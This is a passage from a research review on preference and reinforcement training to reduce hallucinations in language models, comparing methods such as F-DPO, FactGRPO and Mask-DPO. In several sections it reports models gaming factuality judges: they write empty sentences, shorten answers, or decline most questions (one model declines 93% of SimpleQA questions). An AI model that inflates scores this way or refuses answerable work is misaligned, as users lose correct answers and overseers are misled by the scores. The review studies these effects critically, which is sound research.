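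F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs with a true chosen answer and a false rejected one:

loss = −ln σ(β(m − λΔh))

Here m is the DPO margin, as before, and λ is 100 in the main experiments. When Δh is 0, this is ordinary DPO. When Δh is 1, the model must build up a margin of 100 before the loss falls to the level where ordinary DPO starts. With β = 0.1, the push from each pair changes as follows:

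| Margin m | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO, true answer over false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.050 |

The gradient weight starts at twice its value in standard DPO and hardly falls until the margin approaches 100. Since the weight cannot exceed β, raising λ above 100 makes little difference at the start of training, which fits the diminishing returns that Chaduvula and colleagues observed. F-DPO does the opposite of capped-margin DPO, which stops widening the margin early to prevent confident errors. F-DPO might therefore make the remaining errors more confident, but the experiments measured accuracy and helpfulness, not confidence.

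The data came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. To get enough pairs with one true and one false answer, the researchers had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers. The final set had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with a true answer preferred over a false one, 15,000 with two true answers and 10,000 with two false ones.

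They tested seven chat models on separate questions from the same data. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of all answers that scored below 5. "DPO, flipped" means ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs. They tested it on five of the seven models.

| Model | Original | DPO | DPO, flipped | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
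| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | not tested | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | not tested | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, but Gemma 2 2B still had a higher rate than before training. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of about 500 questions, so the improvement in Gemma 2 9B from 7.2% to 6.8% would amount to only two answers.

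Flipping the misordered pairs was seldom enough on its own. It barely changed the results for Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, where most of F-DPO's gain came from the changed loss. For Gemma 2 9B, however, flipping alone worked slightly better than the full method.

### What GPT-4o-mini's scores measure

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so training can teach a model to give false answers that GPT-4o-mini accepts. Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human ratings on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. That is good evidence that the scores are related to accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini may still have missed the same kinds of errors in both labelling and grading.

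The scores also reflect things other than truth. One test prompt was a request for help with a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied and received a factuality score of 1 because the judge considered the reply illegal and unethical. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing harmful requests. Under the instructions for labelling the training data, an answer also counted as a hallucination if it was vague or left out important facts.

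Qwen3 8B had the largest improvement, but its results varied greatly with the test. Before training, its hallucination rate was 42.4% on the Skywork questions and 1.7% on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. After F-DPO, its AlpacaEval rate rose to 3.0%. GPT-4o-mini also rated 49% of the model's Skywork answers as inadequate in helpfulness before training and 12% after F-DPO. Many of the original answers therefore had problems besides false claims, and F-DPO may have fixed a general fault.

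Another limitation is that the errors are synthetic. A different model made them by changing a correct text, so they may not be statements to which the trained model assigns a high probability, as real hallucinations are. Training may therefore teach the model to avoid the other model's typical wording, or to avoid errors it would rarely have made. The gains cannot come only from recognizing rewritten text, because the tests used answers that the models wrote themselves, but no experiment compared synthetic errors with an equal number of natural ones.

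TruthfulQA provides a check that doesn't depend on the judge's scores, although Chaduvula and colleagues ran it on just one of the seven models, Qwen2.5 14B, with 500 questions:

| Training | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| SFT | 0.371 | 0.286 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.472 | 0.362 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.531 |
| SFT on factual answers, then F-DPO | 0.561 | 0.515 |

On MC1, the model trained with F-DPO answered about 43 more questions correctly than the original model, while the one trained with ordinary DPO answered about 14 fewer. The difference is too large to be noise, so F-DPO changed which of the supplied answers the model gives high probability. The gain did not extend to the free-text scores, and part of it could come from style.

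### Rewarding accuracy during training

Online reinforcement learning, like RLHF, scores new answers that the model writes during training, so it can correct errors that DPO's fixed pairs miss. The obstacle for long answers was slow fact-checking. VeriScore, which looks up each claim on the web, took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut this to under five seconds, using 32 processors for the checking alone.

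The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering. Their method, FactGRPO, samples four answers to each prompt and makes those with an above-average reward more likely. The reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Even without the second term, the formula slightly favours detail, since an answer with a single supported claim and no others scores 0.5, while an answer with 30 claims, all supported, scores 0.97.

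An early experiment showed the need for R. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with DPO. They sampled ten answers per prompt and picked the pair with the largest difference in accuracy, as long as the two lengths differed by no more than about 10%. This condition is a direct remedy for pairs like A over C in the Yo-Yo Ma example. These are the averages over six collections of questions that call for long answers:

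| Training | Supported share of claims | Supported claims | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online: accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then online: accuracy and R | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then online: accuracy, R and detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

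When the online reward included both accuracy and R, the term for overall quality, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer and supported claims rose. DPO reached almost the same accuracy, but with somewhat less detail and a much lower win rate. However, the DPO pairs did not reflect overall quality. When the online reward also left out R, its win rate was 43.5%, so R accounted for about two thirds of the difference in win rate between online training and DPO, and other differences between the methods accounted for the rest. A large reward for detail nearly doubled the number of supported claims but again made the answers less useful.

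The main weakness is that VeriScore was used for both the reward and the final grades, although with different underlying models, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with 11% of the training steps, training only a small set of added weights. The share of supported claims rose by about one percentage point on biographies and three on general factual requests, but the number of supported claims fell. The original large gains still lack independent confirmation, although a run this short cannot refute them.

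Other online rewards balance accuracy and detail differently:

- *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards answers for covering a checklist of facts and for being truthful. It bases the checklist on facts the original model has shown it can state correctly, so training shouldn't push the model towards facts it doesn't know. It needs no web searches during training.
- *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses, as one of its comparison methods, an all-or-nothing reward that penalizes any factual inconsistency. Under such a rule, one error among 30 claims costs as much as 30 errors, which gives the model a reason to write less.
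- Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added accuracy and necessity to a reward that had counted only how many required points an answer covered. Answers became shorter with similar coverage, and the win rate against the original model on a medical test rose from 10.6% to 68.0%.

For short questions, the same tension is between answering and declining. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so answering has a higher expected score only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Amatya and colleagues tested the published model on 500 SimpleQA questions. It declined 93% of them, compared with 10% for the model it started from. The share of attempted answers that were right rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

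### Gains on questions like those in training

In the original experiments, training for accuracy reduced false claims in long answers without removing true ones. Tian and colleagues used DPO on biographies, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used an online reward on varied questions. The models probably improved by making better use of what they already knew, because they were trained on their own answers.

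The improvement a developer can expect is less certain. None of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues compared gave a substantial improvement on long answers. FLAME, for example, removed 2.7 unsupported claims per biography, but also 1.4 supported ones. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have removed about 2.3 unsupported and 1.8 supported claims, so most of the reduction in errors came from shortening the text. The researchers trained each method only once, with smaller budgets than in the original studies, so larger gains remain possible.

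They did confirm one improvement in a published model. FactAlign trains with KTO on labels for whole answers and single sentences. On 190 questions that call for long answers, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims than the original model (12.0 per answer instead of 14.7) and 6% more supported claims. This reduction is real but much smaller than the headline figures for other methods.

Even the large reported gains leave many errors. In responses generated after online training with accuracy and R, VeriScore still found no support for about a third of claims on average, and for more than half of claims in biographies. Some of these claims will be true, since such checkers often reject true statements, but a reader could not assume that any particular detail was correct.

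## Do the gains carry over to other kinds of question?

A model trained to write more accurate biographies usually makes somewhat fewer errors in other long answers too. The gain is smaller or absent on short questions, and the training can make a model much worse on false-premise questions. The questions in these tests are out-of-distribution in that they are unlike the preference pairs. The results matter to any developer who trains on one kind of request and releases a general assistant.

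### Biography pairs and four kinds of test

Yuan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct write several biographies of each of a number of famous people, scored the biographies with FActScore and paired those with different scores. This gave about 2,700 pairs for each model. They trained each model on its own pairs with DPO and with the four variants whose losses were compared earlier, then tested it on:

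- 44 biographies of other people
- 100 open topics, such as an explanation of the company Hypermarcas
- 986 questions with false premises, such as why Albert Einstein was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize)
- 946 short factual questions, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

The figures for biographies and open topics are FActScores, and the others are percentages of questions answered correctly. All come from the 2024 preprint.

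| Model and training | Biographies | Open topics | False premises | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 86.37 | 69.14 | 82.91 | 74.29 | 78.18 |
| DPO | 91.94 | 72.32 | 56.01 | 70.21 | 72.62 |
| IPO | 82.81 | 68.11 | 85.76 | 56.15 | 73.21 |
| KTO | 86.17 | 69.24 | 65.93 | 73.95 | 73.82 |
| CPO | 91.25 | 71.43 | 59.92 | 67.21 | 72.45 |
| RSO | 89.82 | 70.93 | 47.26 | 70.84 | 69.71 |
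| Llama 2 7B, original | 82.11 | 60.37 | 22.99 | 68.09 | 58.39 |
| DPO | 87.35 | 62.37 | 36.18 | 65.11 | 62.75 |
| IPO | 85.66 | 64.30 | 37.03 | 64.67 | 62.92 |
| KTO | 82.88 | 61.25 | 43.99 | 60.92 | 62.26 |
| CPO | 89.15 | 62.31 | 34.49 | 67.44 | 63.35 |
| RSO | 87.63 | 62.18 | 35.76 | 65.08 | 62.66 |

DPO improved Llama 3 on both kinds of long answer. Wrong claims fell from 5.4 to 3.2 per biography and from 12.0 to 10.8 per open topic, while correct claims rose in both, so the improvement did not come from writing less. The open-topic gain is less certain than the biography gain because it is only about three points on 100 prompts.

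The same model answered about 265 more of the 986 false-premise questions wrongly than before. The paper's introduction gives the largest drop as 8.47%, but this is the fall in Llama 3's average across four tests with RSO. On false-premise questions alone, Llama 3 with RSO lost almost 36 percentage points.

Llama 2, by contrast, started at 23% on questions with false premises and improved with all five methods. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that Llama 2 rarely objected to a question before training, so its score had more room to rise than to fall, whereas Llama 3 already tended to object and training could weaken that tendency.

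The results were most consistent on short questions, where accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and method, by between 0.3 and 18 points. Many of the falls are small, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance. The example about Mila Kunis suggests that at least some of these questions concern famous people, as the training biographies did. Changing the form of the question may therefore be enough to lose the benefit, even when the subject is familiar.

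### Did the training change too little?

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor results. In "under-alignment", the model has hardly changed outside biographies, so it makes the same errors as before. In "over-alignment", it has learned something irrelevant from the preference pairs, such as a habit of giving vague praise, and applies it where it does harm. The first problem calls for stronger training on factual accuracy and the second for different pairs.

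To decide between them, the researchers compared the trained and untrained models one token at a time. The trained model wrote an answer. At each position, they gave the untrained model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the token the trained model had chosen. They counted a token as shifted if the two models ranked it differently. Shifted tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in answers on open topics, so they concluded that the training had changed the model too little on open topics.

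That is a reasonable conclusion about open topics, where accuracy also changed little. It doesn't explain the false-premise results, for several reasons:

- The measurement covered only biographies and open topics. It did not include false-premise or short questions, where the losses occurred.
- It used Llama 2, whereas the large fall on false premises was in Llama 3.
- A model that has barely changed cannot lose 27 percentage points. Something in its behaviour on those questions changed a great deal.
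- A few tokens can decide the outcome. A reply that starts by correcting the question and one that starts by answering it may differ at a single early position, and everything after that follows from it.

Another of their experiments counts against the diagnosis. When they trained Llama 2 on more biography pairs, its accuracy on short questions fell steeply. If the problem were too little change, more training should not have lowered accuracy. Larger differences in accuracy between the chosen and rejected biographies did not reliably help either. Pairs with a FActScore gap of 10 to 20 points gave better results outside biographies than pairs with a larger gap.

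Over-alignment therefore looks like a more likely cause of the results on false premises and short questions. Every chosen answer in the training data was a series of statements about a real person, and none corrected the user or consisted of a single name. A model could learn from these answers to supply facts without questioning the request. But Llama 2's improvement on false premises doesn't fit this explanation, so the cause remains uncertain.

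### Pairs about single facts

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, APEFT (atomic preference enhanced factuality tuning), adds preference pairs that each cover a single fact. They took the facts from the training biographies and used only those on which the model's true-or-false replies varied. Suppose a model replies "true" seven times out of ten when given the statement that Tom Cruise was born in 1962. The statement is true, so "true" becomes the chosen answer and "false" the rejected one. Single-fact pairs avoid a problem with long biographies, where a preference doesn't show which of the many claims made one biography better or worse.

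They added 2,063 such pairs to the biography pairs and trained both models again. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Training | Biographies | Open topics | False premises | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.37 | 69.14 | 82.91 | 74.29 | 78.18 |
| DPO | 90.69 | 69.49 | 67.30 | 77.27 | 76.19 |
| IPO | 84.75 | 65.27 | 95.99 | 72.53 | 79.63 |
| KTO | 84.86 | 64.73 | 96.80 | 77.35 | 80.93 |
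| CPO | 90.22 | 69.58 | 92.41 | 75.42 | 81.91 |
| RSO | 88.11 | 69.40 | 71.20 | 80.23 | 77.23 |

All five averages are higher than with biography pairs alone. But the averages for DPO (76.19) and RSO are still below the original model's. KTO, CPO and IPO exceed it, though KTO and IPO do so only because of their very high scores on false premises. Both are less accurate than the original model on biographies and open topics. CPO is the only method that improved all four scores.

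Compared with training on biography pairs alone, training with the added pairs made Llama 3 less accurate on open topics with every method and on biographies with every method except IPO. With DPO, almost all of the earlier gain on open topics disappeared.

The preprint reports an average benefit of 3.45% from the added pairs, but the average benefit calculated from its results table is 4.1 percentage points over the ten combinations. The 3.45% figure is missing from the abstract of the version that Yuan and colleagues published in April 2025. Both figures measure the benefit over training on biographies alone, not over the original model.

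A control experiment suggests why the scores moved as they did. In place of the single-fact pairs, Yuan and colleagues added pairs of right and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions about famous people. Compared with biography pairs alone, accuracy on short questions rose in all ten combinations, and accuracy on false premises fell in all ten. Quiz pairs improved quiz answers, then, while pairs that asked for a verdict of true or false made Llama 3 much better at spotting false premises. In both cases the gain was largest on the test that most resembled the added pairs. (A few of the figures may be copying errors. With quiz pairs and IPO, the two Llama models have identical biography results down to the number of claims.)

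### What a false-premise score leaves out

A model can score well on a test made up only of false-premise questions by objecting to everything. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for handling false premises on four benchmarks that also contain ordinary questions. Most of the methods used prompts, and a few changed the model itself. In almost every setting, methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on ordinary ones, because they made the model reject true premises as well.

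Fact-checking was the weak point. Llama 3 8B rejected 97 of 100 false assumptions about cancer but accepted only 26 of 116 true ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a far more capable model, rejected 93 of the false assumptions and accepted 38 of the true ones.

False premises are also less common in ordinary use than in benchmarks. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen labelled 100 real questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and found a false premise in about 13%. The sample is small, and the share may be higher in medicine or law. Applying this weight to Yuan and colleagues' results for Llama 3, with their short questions as the ordinary ones, gives a rough idea of the overall effect:

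| Llama 3 8B | 13% false premises, 87% short questions |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% |
| DPO, biography pairs | 68.4% |
| DPO, single-fact pairs added | 76.0% |
| DPO, quiz pairs added | 74.3% |
| KTO, single-fact pairs added | 79.9% |

On this mix, DPO with single-fact pairs scores about the same as the original model instead of two points lower. The fall on short questions matters as much as the far larger fall on false premises, because short questions are much more common. The short questions also suggest that KTO did not reach 96.8% on false premises by objecting to everything. That should have lowered its accuracy on these ordinary questions, but its accuracy rose by three points.

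### Training on the right sentences

In Yuan and colleagues' pairs, a chosen biography can contain false statements and a rejected one can contain true statements, so DPO can train the model toward false statements and away from true ones. *Mask-DPO* describes a way to avoid this. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes 32 answers, and a second model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as correct or not. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one.

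The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so it is easy to leave some out. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(β(M_w − M_l))

Here M_w is the sum of ln(π/π_ref) over only the correct sentences of the chosen answer, and M_l is the same sum over only the false sentences of the rejected answer. Suppose the chosen answer about a cellist has three true sentences and one that gives the wrong birth year. Ordinary DPO makes the wrong year more likely along with the rest. The mask leaves that sentence out of the sum, so the loss does not directly raise its probability.

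The training set had 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. The 177 test questions were on other topics. The researchers also tested the model on 183 biographies, which were not part of the training. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary DPO on the ANAH-v2 labels and with Tian and colleagues' method, which uses different labels.

| Test and checker | Original | Tian and colleagues' method | DPO on ANAH-v2 labels | Mask-DPO |
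|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, ANAH-v2 | 49.2% | 56.8% | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| New topics, FActScore | 19.4% | 22.7% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
| Biographies, FActScore | 30.3% | 38.0% | not reported | 39.4% |

The 28-point gain on new topics was measured with the same checker that labelled the training data. With FActScore as the checker, the gain is about six points. Correct facts per answer barely changed (5.95 before and 5.90 after), and wrong ones fell from 21.3 to 18.6, a modest reduction of about 13%.

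Part of the difference may arise because ANAH-v2 counts sentences that state no facts as correct, so a model can raise its score by writing more of them. The paper prints an answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, from before and after training. The later answer opens with a sentence introducing some key facts and closes with one expressing hope that they helped. It also describes the pendant's purpose as poorly documented, whereas the reference text calls the pendant a fertility symbol.

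On biographies, the score rose from 30.29% to 39.39% without any training on that task. The average number of wrong facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and right facts from 16.8 to 12.2. Cutting the same number of facts at random would have left about 17.9 wrong and 9.5 right. Most of the drop in errors therefore came from shorter biographies, but the training removed wrong facts more often than chance would. Tian and colleagues' method scored 1.4 points lower but kept 15.9 right facts, so a reader who wants detail might prefer it.

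This is better transfer than Yuan and colleagues found on short questions, but the two kinds of question are also more alike here. Although an explanation of a pendant and a biography have different subjects, both are long descriptions of a single thing.

### More topics or more questions?

The researchers behind *Mask-DPO* also varied the training data, with ANAH-v2 as the checker:

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
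|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The last row is the same full data set in both columns. For the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better, by 4.0 points in the first row and 1.5 in the second, though 1.5 points is a small difference on a test of 177 questions. Covering more topics is still plausible advice, because a model probably learns less from a third question about the same topic than from a first question about a new one.

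They explain this with a hypothesis about how a model stores knowledge. In this hypothesis, each topic is a point in a network, and topics that the model represents similarly lie close together. The model hallucinates when it slips from one topic to a neighbour, for example by giving another musician's birthplace when asked about a cellist. Training on one topic separates it more clearly from its neighbours, so answers about those neighbours improve too. The network differs between models because each model learns its own similarities in pretraining.

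The hypothesis predicts that training helps most on topics near those in the test. The researchers sorted the training topics by their distance from the test topics and trained separately on the near half and the far half. When they measured distance with the model's own internal representations, training Llama 3.1 8B on the near half gave 73.4%, and training it on the far half gave 68.9%. With another model's representations, the gaps were 0.2 and 0.9 points, hardly different from the 0.6 between two random halves. InternLM2 7B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 2.4 points using its own representations and at most 1.3 using others.

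This is fair evidence that the gains shrink with distance from the training data, as measured using the model. Grouping the data by question similarity instead of topic similarity produced almost no gap. But the main result is a 4.5-point difference on one small test, scored by a checker that rewards empty sentences.

Their other evidence is weaker. They argue that if training only changed which answers the model tends to give, picking the best of many answers should remove the difference between the trained and untrained models. With one answer each, the trained model scored 70.7% and the untrained model 47.8%. With the best of 256, they scored 94.1% and 81.0%. Because a gap remains, they conclude that training must have changed the model's knowledge. But the gap shrank from 23 to 13 points, and a change in style would also leave a gap. If the trained model writes more sentences without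 facts, those sentences will raise the scores of its best answers too.

They also found that, after training, names in the chosen answers were closer to their topics inside the network, while names in the rejected answers were further away. But they measured this on 200 of the training pairs, which the training pushes in that direction anyway, so the result does not show that unseen topics changed in the same way.

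*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), an independent study of the internal signs of hallucination, fits the idea that distance matters. It tested classifiers that predict hallucinations from the activity of selected neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their average AUROC was 0.783 within the same field of knowledge but 0.563 in a different field, not much better than chance. If the signs of error differ this much between fields, a model that learns to use them in biographies may not be able to use them in law. However, the study did not involve preference training, and a signal that these classifiers did not detect might still carry over.

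### From one subject to another

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) has a fuller test of transfer between subjects, using SFT instead of preference pairs. A model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a classifier reading its internal state removed the claims that the model appeared not to believe. The researchers then trained the model on what was left. They did this separately for biographies, for plots of books and films, and for medical terms, and tested each model on the other two subjects. These are the results for Mistral 7B Instruct:

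| Tested on | Trained on | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | nothing | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Biographies | biographies | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |
| Biographies | plots | 68.6% | 13.7 | 44.5% |
| Biographies | medical terms | 56.8% | 9.3 | 3.1% |
| Medical terms | nothing | 34.6% | 66.4 | 0.0% |
| Medical terms | biographies | 53.6% | 23.9 | 0.0% |
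| Medical terms | plots | 52.0% | 18.8 | 0.7% |

The share of supported claims rose in every case, and training on another subject gave much of the benefit of training on the same one. But the answers became far shorter. After training on plots, a biography contained about nine supported claims, half as many as before, and the model declined to write almost half of the biographies.

As a control, the researchers in the same study shortened answers by keeping claims at random instead of using the classifier. Mistral's accuracy on biographies still rose from 29.6% to 53.4%, so much of the gain that carries over between subjects may come from a habit of writing briefly. Llama 2 7B Chat gave similar results, except that training on medical terms slightly lowered its accuracy on plots.

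### From long answers to short ones

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains from training on long answers carry over to short ones, using Qwen3 8B and 4B. They trained on real WildChat requests that called for facts. For DPO, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and paired the most and least accurate ones that were within 10% of each other in length. They compared DPO with two kinds of online reinforcement learning. One rewarded the share of claims that VeriScore found to be supported. The other gave a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

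The figures below are the share of wrong claims in long answers and, for short answers, the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it could also say "I don't know".

| Training | 8B, long | 8B, short | 4B, long | 4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Online, all or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

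DPO reduced errors in long answers by a similar amount in both models. Less than half of that gain carried over to short questions in the larger model, and almost none did in the smaller one. The larger model gave fewer wrong answers on PopQA, but its accuracy when forced to guess fell slightly, from 20.2% to 18.6%, so the reduction did not come from better recall.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* tested only long answers, and the VeriScore row helps fill that gap. The gain extended to short questions, more so in the larger model, but that model's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 54.7% to 42.2%.

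The all-or-nothing reward carried over best, through abstention. On PopQA, the 8B model went from answering about 92% of questions to 45%. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. If it had declined the same number at random, it would still have answered about 35% of all questions wrong, so it chose which questions to decline reasonably well. It was also selective in biographies, where its total claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but its correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6.

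Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results of DPO to its fixed set of answers, which become less like the model's own as it trains. Another possible explanation is that both answers in a pair had to be of similar length, so a short admission of ignorance could hardly ever be chosen over a long fabricated answer. The all-or-nothing reward, by contrast, gave such an admission full marks. The gains from DPO might therefore carry over better if its pairs included admissions of ignorance, but the experiment did not test this.

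### From short answers to long ones

Training on short questions is practical because a checker can compare each answer with a known one. For *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 181,000 Chinese questions in 21 fields from popular encyclopedia pages. They sampled several answers to each question from the model being trained, then used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers. In their tests on Qwen and Baichuan models, this improved results on all seven benchmarks, which covered factual accuracy, helpfulness and general skills. Methods that trained on open-ended requests, such as biographies, lowered some scores.

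Their explanation is that scores for long answers mix accuracy with length and contain many checking errors, so training on them doesn't clearly reward accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' quiz pairs support part of this, since they improved short answers with every method. But the same pairs made both Llama models worse on questions with false premises, so a gain on seven benchmarks does not guarantee a gain on every kind of question.

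The choice of questions also limits the result. The encyclopedia pages all had at least 500,000 views, and "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, on the grounds that the model should be able to recall such popular facts. That is sensible for these questions, but a model that has learned never to abstain could give more false answers than before on obscure ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on short and long questions together. On short questions, a right answer earned a reward of 1, declining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. After training, Qwen3 4B declined about 30% of requests for biographies, and MiMo 7B about 20%. The researchers conclude that the caution learned on short questions carried over to long ones. However, a long answer earned the main reward in training only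 if every claim in it was supported. An answer with no claims may have qualified for that reward, so the models could have learned to decline directly from the long questions.

The same study includes a cleaner test of transfer, in which models trained on the short questions in TriviaQA were tested on the much harder short questions in SimpleQA. Qwen3 4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Among the questions it answered, the share it got right rose from about 4% to 12%. It had become better at choosing which questions to answer, but nearly all of the change was that it abstained more often. *TruthRL* (2025) reports similar transfer after reinforcement learning on one set of factual questions, with tests on that set and three others.

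### Shifts that these studies do not cover

Most of these tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but not on false premises. Chen and colleagues' DPO results carried over better in the larger of their two models, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. Larger models also have more good behavior that fine-tuning can remove, as happened with Llama 3.

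Few studies have looked at changes of language. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's own probabilities separate true statements from false ones in eight languages. Their method's AUROC was 0.78 in English but 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. They then trained models to bring the signal in other languages closer to the English signal, which made open-ended text more accurate. Although this was not preference training, it suggests that pairs scored by the model itself would be less reliable in Hindi than in English, and that a model might not apply what it learned from English pairs when working in Hindi.

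The DPO experiments also didn't test questions about invented festivals or events after the training cutoff, which is where this subject began. Yuan and colleagues' false-premise questions come closest, but a question with a wrong detail about Einstein poses a different problem from one about a person who never existed. Chaduvula and colleagues' gain on multiple-choice TruthfulQA doesn't fill this gap either, because that benchmark covers popular misconceptions.

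The DPO transfer studies counted right and wrong answers, but they also did not report how confident the model was in the wrong ones, as measured by the probability it gave them.

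## Can models be trained to say they do not know, and at what cost?

Models can learn to decline questions they would get wrong, but they usually also learn to decline some they would get right. In the experiments below, the number of right answers lost for every wrong one removed ranges from almost zero to nearly three. This ratio depends on how the trainer decides what the model doesn't know, and on how the training changes the answers the model still gives.

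Trainers can put "I don't know" into SFT examples, rank it above a false answer in preference pairs, or reward it in reinforcement learning. They can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate component withhold doubtful answers.

### "I don't know" as the correct answer

The standard SFT method, R-Tuning, tests the model on each training question and changes the reference answer to "I don't know" where the model fails. The version in *TruthRL* samples 256 answers and makes this change only if all of them are wrong, so one lucky guess is enough to train the model to answer a question it doesn't know. A checker can also reject right answers because of their wording, which teaches the model to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

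*TruthRL* compares this method with others on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answering from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on reference answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, right answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
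| Reinforcement learning, abstaining is free | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Most of the accuracy the model lost in SFT with "I don't know" labels was due to SFT itself. The model lost 14.3 points of right answers and only 5.0 points of wrong ones, but ordinary SFT without these labels also lowered accuracy by 11 points. Compared with ordinary SFT, the labels removed 31.6 points of wrong answers and 3.1 of right ones. Compared with reinforcement learning for right answers only, free abstention removed 40.9 points of wrong answers and 4.1 of right ones. In both cases the model lost about one right answer for every ten wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, this ratio was almost twice as high, but again nearly the same for both methods. The finished models differ mainly in how well they answer, and much less in how well they choose when to abstain.

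### Invented terms as training data

Labels based on a model's own mistakes have to be made again for each model. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) avoided this in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* with HypoTermInstruct, a set of questions that each pair an invented term with a real one. The example answers explain the real term and say that the other doesn't exist. They checked the invented terms against three search engines and a large text corpus, so the labels should be right for almost any model. A label is wrong if the search missed a real use of the term, or if someone has since given the name to something real.

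They replaced about 13% of a set of 68,856 ordinary SFT examples with these questions, keeping the total the same. They then trained four models with and without the replacement, under 100 different training settings each. The test questions covered topics that were not in the training data. The table shows the median change in each score, in percentage points:

| Model | Invented terms | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
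|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
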